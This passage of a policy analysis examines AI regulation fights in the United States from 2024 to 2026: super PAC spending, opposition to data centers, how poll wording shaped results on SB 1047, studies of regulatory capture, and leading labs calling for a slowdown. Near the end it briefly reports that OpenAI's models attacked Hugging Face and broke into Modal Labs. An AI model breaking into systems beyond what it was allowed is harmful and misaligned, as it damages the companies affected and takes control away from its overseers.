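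The results show that the industry's money could not protect its candidates in a bad year for their party, and they give no sign that opposing AI regulation won anyone votes. Leading the Future's behavior before the election is better evidence of whether that position won votes. In July it had about $31 million in reserve, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that its biggest spending might be still to come. It then stayed out of most close races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. Leading the Future may also have wanted to avoid offending whichever party won, and spending in safe seats still earns goodwill from people who will vote on AI bills.

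That goodwill could matter more than a lost Senate race, because companies can still influence the details of a bill after a poor election result. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank, and OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025.

### The data center protests

Many ordinary people mobilized against the AI industry in 2026. They mainly opposed data centers, large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The biggest use as much electricity as a city and can need a lot of water for cooling. People living nearby worry about power bills, water supply and the loss of land, and often see few permanent jobs in return.

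In October 2026, residents protested outside the municipal building in Kenilworth, New Jersey, against a data center. Others had gathered at the Utah Capitol that May, according to Bond and McDaniel (2026). In November, voters decided against AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. These votes are much clearer evidence than the congressional results because people voted directly on the question, without a candidate's party being involved. But the measures were held in places where opponents were organized enough to get them on the ballot.

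Data centers were also an issue in races for Congress. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran advertisements that called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and presented Graham as more interested in Trump's data center plans than in the cost of living. Andrews won a seat that Republicans had expected to keep. In a Utah primary, however, Representative Blake Moore beat Karianne Lisonbee, who had attacked his position on the Stratos project, a huge data center planned for the state. Moore defended data centers as important to national security but wanted local communities to have a say.

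By the tests set out at the start, the opposition to data centers is a public backlash, with protests, votes and broad support in polls. It resembles the revolt against the seatbelt interlock because the burden is concrete and affects people's daily lives. But drivers in that revolt were rejecting a government rule, while most data center protesters want governments to be stricter with companies.

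They also want something different from what SB 53 or the RAISE Act provides. Those laws concern catastrophes, not where developers build data centers, so a developer could obey both and still raise a town's electricity bills. A company could also satisfy the town by paying for its own power plant and recycling its water, then use the data center to train a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Refusing permission in one county doesn't make the model safer, because the company can usually build in another.

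The two causes overlap more when opponents ask for a statewide or national moratorium on data centers, as Lasher did. A broad enough ban would slow the growth of computing power, which some people who fear catastrophe would welcome. Companies that favor safety rules would be unlikely to support such a ban, because Anthropic needs data centers as much as OpenAI does. Politicians have also treated the causes differently. The preemption proposal that Trump requested in December 2025 was to spare most state rules on data centers but not frontier safety laws.

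## What the public wanted: polls on AI regulation and how their wording matters

Polls are the main evidence of what people thought of AI safety laws, because the ballot measures of November 2026 were about data centers, not safety plans or tests for frontier models. The polls can look contradictory. In May 2024, one poll found that 77 percent of likely voters in California supported the proposal behind SB 1047, but in August another pollster found 28 percent support.

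### Seven polls on SB 1047

Two sponsors of SB 1047 paid for polls that described the bill in nearly the same way. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which reached 800 people by phone and online. They read or heard that companies would have to test "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" before releasing them. If a test showed that someone could use a system to cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards or answer to the attorney general. In September, YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) surveyed voters across the country, and 78 percent supported the bill as described. Economic Security Project Action commissioned that survey as a co-sponsor of the bill, according to its *New YouGov National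 Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047 and promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full questions. Before mentioning the bill, the pollsters told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, in a state of about 39 million people. They then said that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars for not following "orders from state bureaucrats". They added that some people expected such rules to drive investment and jobs away.

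The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, gave arguments from both sides. In its July question, printed in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the institute mentioned supporters' fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also said that opponents considered these fears exaggerated and expected red tape to push companies out of the state and hurt small and open-source developers. The institute asked again in early August, as its *Poll* reports, and later that month, when support reached 70 percent, according to The American Prospect. In September it wrote new questions with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

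| Poll in 2024 | Sponsor | Respondents | Arguments given | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder, May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely voters, California | None against | 77% | Not given |
| AI Policy Institute, July | The institute | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | The institute | 1,000 voters, California | Both sides | 65% | 25% |
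| Bold Decision, August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely voters, California | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute, late August | The institute | California voters | Both sides | 70% | Not given |
| YouGov, September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters, nationwide | None against | 78% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | The institute | 1,018 likely voters, California | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

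### Which phrases drove the gap

Both poll questions made SB 1047 seem easy for most people to judge by leaving out the other side's concerns. The Chamber's question did not mention safety, testing or catastrophe, so respondents could not learn from it why anyone wanted the bill. The sponsors' question did not mention fines, startups or the new agency.

A Chamber spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the poll's wording came directly from the bill. That was partly true, because the poll ended on August 12, three days before Wiener removed the new regulator from the bill. But under the bill's cap, a first fine could reach $20 million only if a company had spent $200 million on computing power for one model, which few small startups could afford. Wiener called the question the most "manipulative push poll question I've ever seen".

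The sponsors' wording was more accurate but also one-sided. It said that companies would need only "reasonable safeguards", and only after a test had found a catastrophic danger, which sounds like almost no burden. It left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the possible effect on open models.

The threat to jobs probably did not turn people against the bill by itself. The institute's July question also warned that companies might leave California, and respondents still supported the bill by 59 percent to 20. The Chamber's question differed more in leaving out the case for the bill and describing fines on small firms. These polls cannot show how much each phrase contributed, because they also differed in their samples and in the questions that came first. To measure that, a pollster would have to give different versions to randomly chosen parts of one sample, which none of these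 pollsters reported doing.

The September poll asked one sample about the bill in three ways. After a summary with arguments from both sides, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. When the pollsters set out the arguments at more length, 54 percent agreed more with supporters and 28 percent with opponents. When they named public figures on each side, including Hinton and Musk for the bill and Pelosi against it, the result narrowed to 48 percent against 33. The questions do not measure quite the same thing, but the results suggest that a well-publicized campaign could have reduced the bill's lead.

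### "Not sure" and the apparent rise in support

Some of the differences between polls come from the answer choices. In YouGov's survey, 80 percent wanted Newsom to sign the bill and 20 percent wanted him to reject it, but the published question had no "not sure" option. The AI Policy Institute's July poll included one, and 34 percent chose it, while 52 percent wanted him to sign and 14 percent wanted a veto. Among those who chose a side, 79 percent wanted him to sign, almost the same as in YouGov's poll. The two polls sampled different populations, but their headline figures of 80 and 52 percent may reflect much the same balance of opinion.

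The institute's polls also appear to show support rising from 59 to 65 percent between July and early August. Opposition rose too, from 20 to 25 percent, as the undecided share fell by about half. Among those with an opinion, support fell from 75 to 72 percent. Each poll had a margin of error of about five points, so even the rise from 59 to 65 could be chance. Support of 70 percent in late August is harder to explain by chance, but the September poll with Ball, which used different wording, found 62 percent.

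### What people can say about a bill they do not know

The published results of the July poll, YouGov's survey and the Chamber's poll include no question about whether respondents had heard of SB 1047. Most respondents probably knew little or nothing about the bill. In the July poll, 38 percent could not say how their legislators should vote, even after reading about it.

People can still react sensibly to a description of a bill. The polls are good evidence that most Californians liked the idea of testing powerful AI systems for catastrophic dangers, but weaker evidence of their views on the bill's details. In August, 69 percent told the institute that whistleblower protection should be broad and cover contractors, but few can have had a view on contractors before someone asked. The institute's director went too far in calling these results an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill as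 it stood before Wiener's amendments.

No neutral organization seems to have polled on SB 1047. In *Californians Want Controls on AI*, Lovely (2024) defended the bill but acknowledged that sympathetic groups had commissioned or conducted the favorable surveys. The September poll is the most useful because a supporter and an opponent agreed on its wording. It found majority support for the bill among Democrats (68 percent), independents (58 percent) and Republicans (53 percent).

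Tech workers did not obviously disagree with other voters. The AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports that they favored the bill by 64 percent to 17 percent in July. The figure is rough because tech workers made up only part of the sample of 1,000.

### Polls on preemption

Polling on the 2025 moratorium has the same weakness. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, reported in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* that 59 percent of 1,022 voters surveyed opposed a provision in the budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans opposed it by 50 percent to 31. That question described the provision fairly. A much less fair question asked whether Congress should leave state rules alone since a ban "could roll back protections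 for kids and teens". Seventy percent agreed, but some of them may only have wanted to protect children.

Whether people prefer federal or state rules depends heavily on the options a poll offers. In the Chamber's poll, 51 percent thought the federal level best for AI safety policy and 25 percent preferred the state level. When the institute and Ball asked what should happen if Congress did nothing, 47 percent wanted California to lead and 34 percent wanted only federal rules. Common Sense Media let people choose both levels, and 73 percent did. These answers are compatible, because many people may think AI is a national matter and still want their state to act while Congress does not. Industry groups could therefore cite real support for federal rules, but the House moratorium contained no such rules.

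A Massachusetts poll reported in July 2026 asked about measures closer to those in the laws that states had passed. GBH (2026), a Boston broadcaster, reported that respondents generally supported nine measures, including yearly updates to safety plans, protection for employees who report problems, and fines of up to $1 million per violation. These resemble the rules in SB 53.

### Did opinion turn as the rules advanced?

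If there was a public backlash against regulation, support for it should have fallen while lawmakers were passing rules. The best test would be to ask random samples the same question about safety laws every year from 2023 to 2026. No such series exists for rules on frontier AI, but the Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life.

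| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Public concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and before most of the fights over regulation, then barely changed. People can worry about AI and still distrust the government to regulate it, so the poll series does not measure support for laws. But a public this uneasy about AI was unlikely to be angry about rules on AI companies.

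Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI improved for two years, then worsened in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to nearly 40 percent, and to nearly half among adults under 30, according to Semafor. Americans may therefore have been growing slightly more comfortable with AI during the campaigns against SB 1047 and for the moratorium, though these findings concern the technology rather than its regulation.

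The few questions about regulation itself show little decline in support. The University of Maryland found in 2024 that 84 percent supported banning deepfakes in campaign advertisements and 83 percent supported labeling all publicly shared deepfakes. Both figures were 80 percent when it asked again. In 2026, after California and New York had enacted their frontier laws, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reported that 65 percent of Americans said government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans gave that answer, although the question also allowed them to say that regulation had gone too far.

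*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In it, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. The last group is the closest thing in these polls to a measure of accelerationist opinion, though most people in it have probably never heard of e/acc.

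### Better samples, and what wording still changes

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent national surveys, all of which recruited people at random. He excluded polls that rely on online panels anyone can join. To show why, he cites one such poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3 percent. His rule would probably exclude most of the SB 1047 polls, which interviewed people online.

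All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap depended on the answer choices. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or harm, and 55 percent expected more harm while 34 percent expected more good. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 percent chose, leaving only 9 percent mostly excited. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of American and British research, found more mixed evidence on overall feeling, with expectations possibly leaning toward concern.

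In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe AI poses such a risk, but a person may be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. Nor can a legislator tell from the answer how much to spend on preventing it.

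Wording also affects how partisan the issue looks. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats but 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious. Opponents of regulation may have more room to persuade Republicans than Pew's results suggest.

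### Safety against innovation

Many of these questions let people ask for safety without giving anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg made respondents choose between pairs of hypothetical plans, and also rate both plans in each pair. The plans differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers measure which features change people's decisions.

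People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan that put safety first than one that put innovation first, or about 56 percent against 44 if both aims appeared equally often. This effect was roughly four times as large as that of who was in charge or at what level. Each choice also depended on the plans' other features, so the 56 percent is not the share of people who prefer safety. The result still suggests that the public is less one-sided than a vote of 78 percent to 12 implies. People also gave innovation-first plans an average rating above the middle of the scale.

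Americans, Britons and Germans had the strongest preferences for safety, and all three publics favored government over company control. Left-right ideology made no difference to these choices. The plans concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so the results are weak evidence of opinion on compute thresholds or on models that could help make a biological weapon. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender and education, but a commercial survey company recruited the respondents, and Roser's standard is stricter.

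Germany was the only EU member in the study, and the researchers did not ask about the AI Act or its delay. Their results make it unlikely that Germans were demanding weaker safety rules in December 2025, but do not show whether Europeans minded waiting until late 2027 for the high-risk rules. Opinion elsewhere is often more favorable to AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), a Gallup report on 37 countries, found more optimism than concern overall, but high levels of worry in Western countries.

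### Support without much urgency

Support for a rule matters less to a politician if few people will base their vote on it. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked Californians how they would react if their state representative backed SB 1047. Thirty-eight percent said they would be more likely to vote for that person and 16 percent less likely, but 47 percent said it would make no difference. These figures probably overstate the effect, because respondents had just answered a dozen questions about the bill. The institute itself described AI as less salient than other political issues.

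In the sponsors' May poll, 86 percent called AI safety rules an important priority for California, but respondents judged that priority without comparing it to others. CalChamber's *The People's Voice*, a broader 2024 survey of the state's voters, found that people wanted more attention to jobs, housing, crime, homelessness and schools. AI was not among the main concerns it reported. The Chamber had its own political aims, but the concerns it listed are familiar ones. A governor who saw these figures could reasonably have expected a veto to displease most people with an opinion but lose him few votes.

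Evidence for 2025 is thinner. In the poll for Common Sense Media, 52 percent said the moratorium made them less likely to support the budget bill, but many of them may already have disliked it. Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion at the Pew Research Center, told 80,000 Hours that AI was not "very front of mind" for most people. About a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" on some of Pew's questions about AI.

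By 2026 AI had become a more prominent issue, partly because it was tied to worries voters already had. The Dallas Express reported on a California poll in which 37 percent named the economy as the state's top issue and 63 percent expected AI to eliminate jobs. Some people who answered "the economy" may therefore have been thinking partly of AI. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried about his own job, among other things, and could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate.

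In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. About half considered innovation that important, and slightly fewer said the same of competition with China. Although 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, and voters who see no difference between the parties on an issue have difficulty rewarding one of them for it.

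None of these surveys measures how much people would give up for safety. AP-NORC's respondents rated each goal separately, so they could favor both strict control and a growing economy. The institute came slightly closer to measuring this trade-off in July 2024, when it warned Californians that overly harsh rules could drive companies away. Fifty-seven percent still wanted the state to lead on regulation, 16 percent wanted it to avoid harsh rules, and 27 percent were unsure. But the institute did not ask whether they would accept a specific loss of jobs, higher prices or a longer wait for new medicines.

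### Officials and the public

Local officials did not turn against regulation either. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials in counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 2023, with just over 500 in each wave. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43 to 68 percent, and increased from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

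They also became more pessimistic about AI's effects over the rest of the century. In 2022 they were almost evenly divided on whether these would be good or bad, but by 2023, 55 percent expected bad effects and 22 percent expected good ones. Public concern in Pew's series rose sharply over the same period. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but both groups became more worried after ChatGPT appeared.

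The survey ended before SB 1047 existed, and local officials seldom write rules for frontier models, so their views cannot explain what Newsom or Congress did later. It may be more revealing that 52 percent of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while only 30 percent felt well enough informed. If state and federal lawmakers were similarly unsure, they had reason to defer to people who understood the technology, many of whom worked for the companies the rules would regulate.

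## Whom the opponents represented

Most polls found majorities in favor of AI safety rules, so the opponents did not speak for most of the public. Critics said they were protecting corporate profits. The opponents said they were defending startups, researchers and open-source developers, or the country's interest in new technology, and many added that billionaires backed safety groups too. Several of these accounts can be true at once.

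### Corporate self-interest

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as an outcome that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. By this definition, a company that persuades lawmakers not to adopt a bad rule has influenced policy without capturing it.

In January and February 2024, around the time Wiener introduced SB 1047, researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence, meaning efforts to shape how officials see the problem, for example by telling them that regulation would let China win an AI race. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings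 and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence through universities in 10. Only four experts considered donations important, but the interviews took place before the industry set up its large super PACs.

Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all, but in the AI debate "capture" usually means that large companies use strict rules to keep out competitors. Only three experts discussed that possibility, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in an industry with billion-dollar training runs. The later fights mostly fit the experts' main fear, because companies put far more effort into blocking or weakening rules than into obtaining strict ones.

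But these opinions came from a small group, some of whom were recruited through personal referrals. Most of them did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, so they might have disagreed about which outcomes harmed the public.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. They collected 2,664 written comments submitted to federal agencies on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared different kinds of commenters after adjusting for comment length.

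Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. They note that industry has much larger advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional hearings.

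The study counts the sources cited in comments but does not record whether a comment favored regulation or whether an agency acted on it. An official may give more weight to a developer's unsourced statement about its own model than to a comment with many citations. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so some companies may leave that work to their associations.

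Tran and colleagues left out 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80 percent of them from individuals, along with near-identical comments from mass campaigns. Their results are therefore a poor guide to ordinary people's views. The one campaign they reproduce came from artists and small businesses in the entertainment industry, who objected to copyright exceptions for AI companies. This is only one example, but these writers wanted the government to be stricter with AI companies.

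Birhane, Angius and colleagues read 100 news articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and identified 249 instances of 27 mechanisms that they associate with capture, such as lobbying and contentious readings of existing law. The arguments they most often found alongside these mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and harms the national interest. They say they did not measure how much capture occurs. Their count also cannot show whether a particular rule would stifle innovation, because it would include true and false arguments alike.

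Large developers and investors paid for most of the organized opposition, and their demands usually matched the costs a rule would impose on them. Self-interest explains their conduct well, but it explains much less about critics who had no product to protect.

### Startups and academics

Founders had good reason to worry about compliance costs, but their investors organized much of the opposition to SB 1047. Founders who will soon need more money have a reason to agree with investors, even if their own opinions are sincere.

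Startups also disagreed with one another about SB 1047, as small companies in Europe had about the AI Act. Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of AI startups about these bills. Investors could therefore claim support from many founders, but could not claim to speak for startups in general.

Academics are harder to classify. Fei-Fei Li's startup had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, but that does not show that the money shaped Li's views. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". Even if no scholar lies or changes their mind, this support means that lawmakers hear more often from scholars who agree with the industry.

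Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, accepted much of the reasoning behind it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he agrees that society has a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse of new AI systems. He objects that frontier AI advances quickly, so a fixed threshold eventually covers small firms that cannot afford to comply. He proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers who volunteer for oversight. In return, these developers would be protected from lawsuits over their users' misuse of a model. That protection would be valuable to the largest companies, but the certification proposal suggests that Ball was not only trying to defeat regulation.

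### Open-source developers

Open-source developers are the hardest group to classify. Many are individuals or small teams who publish their work for free, and they would lose something if a rule stopped them from publishing, even if they never earned money from it. They do not fit the usual picture of an industry lobby, and they were far too few and too specialized to count as a mass public.

The organizations that spoke for opponents of regulation often had ties to large companies. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, which asked for a veto of SB 1047. Its more than 50 founding members and collaborators included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, as well as CERN, NASA, the Linux Foundation, Cornell University and the University of California, Berkeley. The alliance made the request as a body and did not say which members agreed with it, so its membership list is a poor guide to who opposed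 the bill. Stuart Russell, for example, one of the best-known supporters of SB 1047, is a professor at Berkeley.

Smaller groups also received money from larger firms. Andreessen Horowitz began making grants to open-source AI developers in 2023, and one of the first recipients was Nous Research, whose founder later signed the open letter against SB 1047. Hugging Face has taken investment from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Mozilla earns most of its revenue from a search agreement with Google, but Google had little to gain from Mozilla's defense of open models because it kept its own most capable models closed.

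Some open-source groups were more independent. Chun and colleagues mention LAION, a German nonprofit that lobbied over the EU's AI Act alongside the large companies. Nobody has reliably counted the developers who opposed that law or SB 1047.

Meta's interests also differed from those of a volunteer who publishes models. Meta could afford lawyers, audits and safety tests that the volunteer could not. The volunteer's own models were far below every regulatory threshold, so the volunteer mainly stood to lose access to the large open models that companies such as Meta published. But both wanted the same result on regulation, and Meta's support gave open-source developers influence they could not have paid for.

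Large companies still used the cause of open-source AI in 2026. In July, nearly every major technology company signed an open letter asking the Trump administration to protect it, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic responded to suspicions about its position by saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It did want a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers to copy its abilities.

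### The money behind the safety groups

Supporters of regulation also depended on rich donors, such as Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had funded the Center for AI Safety. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million from Vitalik Buterin. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round that year, and Moskovitz also invested. Critics could fairly ask whether some donors to safety groups would profit from rules that suited Anthropic.

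Supporters and opponents of regulation often knew one another. In his 2025 paper, Ball thanks Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, Nathan Calvin of Encode, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Adam Thierer, who proposed the moratorium. A few dozen specialists seem to have supplied many of the arguments on both sides.

Elites led and funded both the campaign against regulation and the campaign for it. Unlike the opponents, the safety groups were asking for something that most respondents supported when pollsters described it. But the safety groups' donors had worried about AI long before most voters thought about it, and were not acting at voters' request.

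Critics also charged that the proposed rules would entrench the largest laboratories. Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a general version of this argument in *Law Proofing the Future*. Rules for a particular technology impose costs that large firms can absorb, and those firms have the staff and money to influence the drafting. Members of the public seldom organize to stop them because each person has little at stake. Dickinson expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

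The charge fits SB 1047 badly because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. They could still have gained from it if it drove out smaller rivals, but its thresholds exempted nearly all of those rivals.

Dickinson's reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion. A few developers would have borne most of the cost of a safety rule, while everyone would have shared the benefit of a slightly lower chance of catastrophe. The same theory of organized interests therefore predicts that developers will succeed in keeping rules too weak, as most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared.

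### Innovation and national strength

Opponents could also claim to serve people whom polls leave out, such as patients in 2040 who might need drugs that faster AI research could help develop.

Dickinson also offers a reason to distrust the polls. People have tended to greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then regulate it, and Dickinson cites earlier scares over novels, comic books, film, radio and video games. On this account, a majority would probably favor regulation soon after the release of ChatGPT, whether or not the rules were needed. Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts and negligence, which courts can adapt case by case without guessing how a technology will develop.

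Birhane and colleagues point instead to thalidomide, a drug that caused thousands of birth defects and deaths because the standards for testing drugs before sale were too weak. Governments tightened those standards afterwards. Counting past scares cannot show whether AI is more like thalidomide or like comic books, which were harmless, because that depends on what the models can do.

General law also applies mostly after someone has been hurt. A court can make a company compensate the victim of a chatbot's false statement, but no company has enough money to compensate the victims of a pandemic. Dickinson's argument is therefore more convincing for defamation and deepfakes, which the article discusses, than for the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

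The argument about China has support beyond lobbyists. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower development but accepted that rivalry with China limits how far democracies can slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them and create a serious security risk. This is a good reason to reject a delay longer than the lead, but a poor one to reject published safety plans or whistleblower protections, which would delay a developer very little.

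Safety groups also speak for people who cannot answer polls, including future people who would never be born if a catastrophe happened, but neither side has a mandate from them.

### The companies change position

By late 2026, the heads of several large developers, including some that had opposed SB 1047, were asking governments to help slow AI development.

Some of the change came after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the models had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI paused training, and Altman said it might be necessary to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

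On July 28, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Willison put the total at 1,324 a few days later. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, and were not yet asking for a slowdown.

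On September 12, Amodei went further and wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz reported that within nine hours, Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct.

| Company | On SB 1047 in 2024 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thought its benefits likely outweighed its costs | Amodei called for a slowdown and for federal law |
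| OpenAI | Opposed it | Altman backed the slowdown and proposed shared limits |
| Google | Opposed it | Hassabis backed the direction |
| Meta | Opposed it | Some employees signed the July statement |
| xAI, later SpaceXAI | Musk endorsed it | Musk backed the slowdown |

On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, they included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Under these principles, the government could also block training or releases. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, who had helped launch Leading the Future the year before, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.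 Developers would have to prove their safeguards before each further step.

David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser but still co-chaired the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, while companies making many small custom models cannot. In October he had criticized a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would have treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. Sacks warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

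The entrenchment charge is stronger here than it was against SB 1047, because the largest laboratories are now asking for the rules. At the price assumed earlier for SB 1047, 10^25 operations would cost $10 million, which many startups could afford. If audits and resident evaluators cost $5 million a year, they would take up 10 percent of a $50 million annual budget but only 0.05 percent of a $10 billion one. Lawmakers could meet much of this objection with a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53, but this would leave out small models, which VandeHei and Allen note can also be dangerous, especially when users can download and alter them.

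Sacks preferred to hold the companies accountable through product liability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that strict European product liability rules start on December 9, 2026. This approach would not require a new approval system, but many opponents of SB 1047 had objected to liability as well.

In September Sacks had also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it, and said that if they refused, everyone would know they were only seeking regulatory capture. Refusal would be weak evidence of that, because a laboratory that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to the others. It can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to go first. Amodei did report some voluntary restraint, including a six-week delay before Anthropic began training its next model, which was a modest sacrifice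 but a larger one than writing an essay.

The companies may also have acted out of self-interest. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be their only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set, at a time when Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the September appeals had produced no new laws by early December.

### Why an argument's origin does not settle it

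Neither Anthropic's profits nor Amodei's sincerity determines whether his plan would protect the public or crush small companies without making anyone safer. By Wei and colleagues' definition, Sacks would have to show that the plan harms the public interest, not just that a large company proposed it. Critics who dismiss Andreessen Horowitz's objections as lobbying have the same burden.

Readers can check many of the arguments about these laws without knowing who made them or why. For example, the complaint about SB 1047's shutdown requirement was wrong about the final text, and the warning that compute thresholds would become outdated was right.

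Motives matter more when outsiders cannot check a claim. If a company says an audit would cost $20 million, its interest in a high figure is a good reason to ask for the calculation. Alarming claims call for the same caution. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, but hardly anyone outside the companies can test those models. Mandatory outside audits would let independent evaluators do so, which would be useful both to people who distrust Amodei and to those who believe him.
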